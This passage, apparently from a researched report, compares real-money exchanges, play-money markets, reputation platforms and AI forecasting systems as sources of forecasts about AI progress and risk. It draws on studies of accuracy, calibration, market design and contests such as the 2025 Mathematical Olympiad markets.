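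The market data are inconclusive. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

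On the simple theory, this means good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. They also discuss other explanations. AI might shift wealth to rich households that save more, or make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. They say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

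The results also depend on which releases are counted. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. With those releases included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Bond yields may show that investors pay attention to AI, but nobody can yet translate them into a probability of a boom or a disaster.

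### Markets that settle on later forecasts

A market could also avoid the final outcome altogether and pay people according to a later forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a "self-resolving" market of this kind, which works as follows:

1. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state their own probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
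3. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the real outcome.
4. Earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the estimate closer to the last forecast and lose money if they moved it further away.
5. The last few people receive a flat fee, so they gain nothing by adjusting their answers to help themselves.

The payment uses a logarithmic score. If the last forecast is *f*, someone who moves the estimate from *a* to *b* receives an amount proportional to:

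f × ln(b/a) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

Suppose a trader raises the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 10% in a market that multiplies scores by $1,000. The trader earns about $36 if the last forecast is 12% and loses about $17 if it is 5%. Because payment depends on the last forecast, traders don't have to wait for a catastrophe, or survive one, to be paid.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The last forecaster has seen the most information, so their estimate is a reasonable substitute for the truth. But the proof requires forecasters to start from the same beliefs and differ only in the information they later receive. Each forecaster's information must also be independent of everyone else's, given the true outcome. Caplan and Yudkowsky disagree about AI risk despite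 having read many of the same arguments, so they fail the first condition and probably the second.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) criticizes the broader idea of settling an ordinary market on its own final price. Such a market is a bubble, because the contracts are worth only what other traders will pay. In one experiment on whether scientific findings would replicate, the researchers settled the market on its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices were right 75% of the time, but the participants had traded believing that the replication results would decide the payout.

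Polymarket's contract on whether Christ would return before 2027 is a less encouraging example. In February 2026, it stood at 4 cents after more than $22 million in trading, according to *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026). A second contract let people bet on whether the odds in the first would rise above 5%. Gizmodo reported that bettors were pushing up the first price to win money on the second. A contract on next year's Metaculus forecast for AGI would be open to the same tactic, because its traders could submit forecasts themselves.

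## Real money, play money and reputation compared

Researchers have tested since 2003 whether forecasts are more accurate when people can lose money. They have mostly found small differences, though few of their questions were about AI. Exchanges often defend real-money trading on the grounds that the risk of loss makes people forecast more carefully, which would make a price on Kalshi a better guide to AI than a free forecast on Manifold or Metaculus.

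### How to score a forecast

Most of these studies use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose two people forecast whether a laboratory will release its model by March 31 and whether Congress will pass an AI licensing law this year. The laboratory releases the model by that date, but Congress does not pass the law.

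| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Model release (happened) | 80%: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 60%: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Licensing law (did not happen) | 30%: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | 10%: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.065 | 0.085 |

A did better overall. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

A forecaster's score depends heavily on which questions they answer. If B had skipped the question about the model release, B's score would have been 0.01, which looks far better than A's 0.065 but doesn't show who is the better forecaster. Forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions at the same dates.

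Some studies also measure calibration, or whether events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration is easier to achieve than a good Brier score. For example, a person who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which tosses will land heads.

### Football games and world events

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two exchanges on 208 National Football League games in the autumn of 2003. TradeSports, based in Ireland, took real money. NewsFutures gave its members play money, which the richest could use to bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The researchers recorded each site's last price before noon on the day of each game.

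The two sites were almost equally accurate. Their average errors correspond to Brier scores of 0.219 for TradeSports and 0.218 for NewsFutures. When the researchers entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human contestants, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after 14 weeks.

Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors suggested that two effects had canceled out. Real money gives people a better reason to do research, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money site, people can become rich only by forecasting well. Each site's prices also seemed to reflect some information that the other's did not. In theory, someone who traded on either site whenever the other showed a different price would have made a small profit, so the best estimate probably lay between the two prices.

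Servan-Schreiber co-founded NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result. A bigger problem with applying the result to AI questions is that football fans study the teams for pleasure and can read bookmakers' odds for free. Working out whether a laboratory is close to a launch takes more effort or a contact at the laboratory, and traders can profit from either in a real-money market.

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found some support for this distinction. They used a sequential test, which adds up evidence event by event until it clearly favors one side, and found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on events outside sport. This is the best evidence that real money improves accuracy, although it is 20 years old.

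Servan-Schreiber (2026) returned to the question in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, using 12 years of data from Hypermind, his current play-money exchange. Hypermind gives each trader a single allowance of play money, so people who forecast badly lose their influence for good. At the midpoint of each market's life, Hypermind's average Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.165 for 259 markets on Polymarket and 0.199 for 183 on Kalshi.

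Hypermind lists mostly political questions and very few about sport, where outcomes are hard to predict. Reweighting the other exchanges' scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics improved Polymarket's to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151. The questions and years still differed, and Servan-Schreiber concluded only that the three were about equally accurate. Polymarket scored 0.103 and Kalshi 0.192 in the category closest to AI, which combined science, technology and health. Those scores come from roughly 30 and 40 markets, too few to support a ranking.

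All three exchanges were well calibrated, with a typical error of two percentage points or less. But 88% of the Kalshi markets in that test were priced between 45% and 50% at their midpoint. Kalshi's good calibration therefore partly reflects forecasts near even odds, which can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

### Markets against polls

A site like Metaculus has no prices, so it must combine people's stated probabilities another way. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran the first large experiment on whether this works as well as a market. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to a "prediction poll", where people stated probabilities alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

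Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers had adjusted the average in three ways:

- They gave recent forecasts more weight than old ones.
- They gave people with better records more weight.
- They recalibrated the result, usually by moving it away from 50%.

The last adjustment makes sense when people have different evidence. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them. One simple method squares the odds, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9 and the forecast rises from 70% to 84%.

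The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, which is encouraging for anyone who wants forecasts of distant AI milestones. However, the experiment compared two ways of combining opinions, and the market ranked its traders by their earnings in a tournament, so the results don't show what would have happened if the traders had risked their own money.

The analysis also left out the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in the wider project, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. A follow-up by Atanasov and others, *Crowd Prediction Systems*, included them. Small elite crowds were more accurate than larger ordinary ones, while markets and polls were about equally accurate. Accuracy may therefore depend more on who takes part than on whether they trade.

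Combining market prices with people's stated probabilities can also help. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that the combination was significantly more accurate than prices alone, so the traders evidently knew things that their trades had not fully revealed.

### The record of the large exchanges

The 2024 US elections let researchers study markets with far more money in them. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang, of Vanderbilt University, examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, the price favored the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

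Much of the gap in accuracy came from the types of questions offered. Polymarket and, to a lesser extent, Kalshi offered many niche contracts, such as a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a certain word. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy once Clinton and Huang had accounted for this. PredictIt was still more accurate, even though its traders could invest only $850 in a contract. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type.

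Prices also disagreed in ways that traders should have corrected. Contracts on Kamala Harris and Donald Trump should together have cost $1, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they did not. If traders passed up free money in such a famous market, they are unlikely to correct the price of an obscure contract on a benchmark score. Many AI contracts also look more like the niche markets than the market on who will be president. For example, a contract on the gap between two companies' leaderboard scores resembles one on a candidate's winning margin.

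*Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), an Asterisk essay by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, reports a more favorable result for trading volume. Among Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Shorter contracts showed no significant relationship, which fits Clinton and Huang's finding for the last weeks of a campaign. The essay also reports $25 million in trading on dozens of AI markets about which laboratory would have the top model on a given date, and describes these markets as too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or write a law. Most AI trading is in monthly and weekly contracts, for which higher volume has not been shown to improve accuracy.

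Real-money markets have a better record on economic data, which matters for contracts on AI's effects on jobs and prices. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which Kalshi's forecasts of inflation and unemployment had almost the same errors as the Bloomberg consensus of professional economists. In Kalshi's own study, its average error on inflation was 40.1% below the consensus. In August 2026 the company published an analysis of 2.3 million bets, which Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* links to its effort to win Wall Street customers. These results compare Kalshi with economists, so they don't show that it would beat a free forecasting site on the same figures.

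### The same questions on different sites

The most useful evidence comes from questions that appear on several platforms. *Calibration City*, by a programmer known as wasabipesto, describes a project that had linked 931 markets on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket by mid-2025 to grade each platform against others on equivalent questions. Kalshi led overall by only a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, and Metaculus did best on scientific topics. Manifold ranked low, which annoyed its co-founder Austin Chen.

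Yet in the figures that Servan-Schreiber took from the same project a year later, Kalshi and Polymarket had their worst Brier scores in sport. An exchange can beat its rivals at sport and still score poorly there, because games are hard for everyone to predict. This is why wasabipesto had been reluctant to publish a single score for each platform before matching the questions.

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared 64 questions over the periods when they were open on both sites. The average Brier score was 0.084 on Metaculus and 0.107 on Manifold, a statistically significant difference. But a bot had copied the questions from Metaculus to Manifold, so the sample favored subjects that interested Metaculus's users. Manifold's traders did worse even though they could look up the Metaculus forecast.

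A convincing comparison of platforms on AI would need many more questions than now exist. If the difference between two platforms' squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across questions, a researcher would need about 200 matched questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.02. One Manifold user who planned a test against Polymarket aimed for at least 150 pairs and excluded markets that depended on one another. AI questions often do depend on one another, since a single strong model can settle a dozen of them in a week. The Asterisk essay found too little overlap in questions to compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus.

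Single events, meanwhile, prove very little. Just before the 2024 election, Metaculus, Manifold and the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance, while Polymarket and other money markets gave him about 60%. Trump won, and many people declared the money markets right. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that he had been 90% sure that 50% was the better estimate, and that the result should only lower this to 88%:

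0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.88

### Forecasts of AI progress made in 2022

Panels of forecasters have a longer record on AI than the money markets do, and it is not a good one. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including several measures of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they had given to what later happened:

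| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. The Olympiad result was almost four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters', which makes it much stronger evidence than the 2024 election. The combined ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but they are not, because the same general improvement in language models produced all of them.

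The experts may also have benefited from a general optimism about technology. They were more optimistic than superforecasters about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and their forecasts on those questions were less accurate. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Forecasters on Hypermind, who could win prizes, also greatly underestimated first-year progress on MATH, according to a review linked in a comment on a Manifold market. The institute did not compare its panel with a real-money market, so it is unknown whether traders would have predicted the progress. Among the panel's members, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risks, so a good short-term record does not show whose forecasts of catastrophes to trust.

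### One event, several prices

The gold-medal scores of July 2025 make a good test case because several platforms had posted questions about them. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted just before the contest that no AI had yet reached that level. Users' comments give only rough dates for the surviving prices.

| Approximate date | Source | What had to happen | Probability |
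|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AI researcher Paul Christiano | An AI built before the contest gets gold by 2025 | 8% |
| February 2022 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | An AI able to get gold exists by the end of 2025 | At least 16% |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute panel | Gold-medal score by the 2025 contest | 2.3% and 8.6% |
| Early 2025 | Manifold, older market | Christiano or Yudkowsky accepts that an AI got gold | 81% to 85% |
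| Spring to early July 2025 | Manifold, 2025 contest | Gold-medal score, reported within a month | 51% to 70% |
| Same period | "Money markets", according to a Manifold user | Probably gold by an openly released AI | About 30% |
| Mid-2025 | Manifold, smaller market | A model published before the contest gets gold | 12% |

Manifold's play-money traders stood at about 70% when the real-money markets stood at 30%, but the gap may reflect different contract terms rather than better forecasting. Another user replied that the real-money markets probably required an open-source AI. Polymarket's contract named the IMO Grand Challenge as a source, and that project required the AI to be public before the contest. Yudkowsky had complained about this condition in 2022, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could hide a real success.

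The accuracy of a forecast depends on which outcome is used to score it. A 30% forecast has a squared error of 0.49 when scored on whether an AI reached a gold-medal score, but only 0.09 when scored on Polymarket's own terms, under which almost all traders expected "No" even after the July results. The traders may therefore have forecast the contract well while giving the public a poor forecast of AI.

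Manifold's own prices differed just as much. The Manifold market at 12% required a model already public or described in a paper, which ruled out the laboratories' unreleased systems. It had nine traders, so one person could have set the price. The main contest market stood at 69% when it had 142 traders and at 52% when it had 216. Comparing one site's price from April with another's from July would therefore reflect the news in between as much as the traders' skill.

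Metaculus is harder still to compare. According to the terms quoted in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, it asked for the date on which an AI would do well enough, so its users spread their forecasts over a range of dates. Anyone who wanted the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 had to add up the probability assigned to dates before then.

### Cash prizes without bets

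From September 2024, Manifold tried adding cash to its play-money markets by running some of them in a second currency that winners could exchange for dollars. US law generally treats a promotion as an illegal lottery if people pay for a chance to win a prize, but a sweepstakes avoids this by letting people enter for free. Manifold's users received the second currency free or as a bonus when they bought mana, the site's play money. One copy of the Olympiad market's page offers new users 1,000 mana and three units of the prize currency.

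Manifold ended the trial in early 2025 and went back to play money alone, apparently because the prize markets attracted too little trading to justify the extra work of paying winners and complying with the law. No regulator is known to have ordered the company to stop. The prize markets would be harder to revive now because California and several other states have since banned online casinos that use a similar pair of currencies.

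Metaculus can pay prizes more simply, since entry is free and a sponsor provides the money. In its usual tournaments, each person with a positive total score receives a share proportional to the square of that score, so someone with 20 points receives four times as much as someone with 10. This rewards the best forecasters well, but it can also tempt mid-ranked forecasters to give extreme answers and hope for luck.

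Hypermind has paid out only €72,000 in prizes over 12 years, or about €63 for each market in Servan-Schreiber's study. Many laboratory employees could earn more than that in an hour, so the prizes probably matter less to them than their reputation or their interest in the question.

### What each kind of platform can offer

| | Regulated exchange, such as Kalshi | Play-money market, such as Manifold | Reputation platform, such as Metaculus |
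|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | The exchange | Any user | Staff and users, with review by moderators |
| AI questions it can ask | Those that meet federal rules and attract traders | Almost any | Almost any, including ranges of dates |
| Who can take part | Adults who pass identity checks, except insiders | Almost anyone | Almost anyone |
| Main costs | License, market surveillance, safekeeping of money, lawyers | Software and moderators | Question writers, moderators and prizes |

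The free sites have a clear advantage on questions that matter to the public but would make poor commercial products. The annual contest that Metaculus hosts for readers of Astral Codex Ten asked whether the United States would enact an AI safety law or executive order in 2026. Metaculus can also ask about an AI-enabled attack without giving anyone a financial reason to carry one out. When Kalshi chooses questions, it has to consider federal law, settlement disputes and whether anybody will trade.

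Running a real-money exchange is also expensive. Servan-Schreiber and his co-authors pointed out in 2004 that a software failure that would embarrass a play-money site can threaten a real-money exchange's whole business. The exchange can recover its costs from fees, but only on popular contracts. A free site needs donors or sponsors, who may lose interest.

Real money attracts attention, which matters because accurate forecasts are of little use to officials who never read them. CNN and CNBC have agreed to show Kalshi's prices to their audiences, while Metaculus, according to the Asterisk essay, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than 10 years with "minimal institutional impact".

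### AI forecasters

Automated forecasters may soon matter more than the choice between money and reputation. These are usually ordinary language models with added software that makes them search for evidence, divide up the research and estimate a probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked one such system, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

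Agreement on a question that nobody can check until 2040 proves little, but the systems have also done well in contests. Preseen's system came third behind two humans in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions. Alexander estimated that the best systems would score about 31 that July on a scale where Metaculus's professional forecasters scored 36. If the systems kept improving at the recent rate of 0.9 points a month, they would match the professionals around the end of the year.

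Some trading bots already use these markets. Preseen's founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because the system had taken most of the easy money and competitors were now after the rest. Such bots hurt ordinary traders, since their profits come from other people's losses, but they may help people who read the prices, because a bot can correct hundreds of neglected contracts that no human would spend an afternoon on.

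The same bots can enter a free tournament, which weakens the main argument for real money. People may need the prospect of profit to research an obscure benchmark, but a bot will do it if someone pays the $8 per question. A research group could buy forecasts on 1,000 AI questions for about $8,000 without CFTC approval.

These 1,000 forecasts would not be independent, however, because systems built on the same few models are likely to share mistakes, including mistakes about AI. When Alexander asked about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by checks on data centers, FutureSearch's forecast was 1% and Preseen's was 2.2%. He did not fully trust either figure, partly because AI experts had previously forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters. Both systems have good records on elections and wars within the next year, but those records are a weak guide to how well they forecast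 events with no precedent.

The bots may also depend on the markets they compete with. *The copier line* examines ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and Infer, and the systems receive the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system can do well on those questions by repeating that price, but it could not do so on an AI question that no one had yet traded or forecast.
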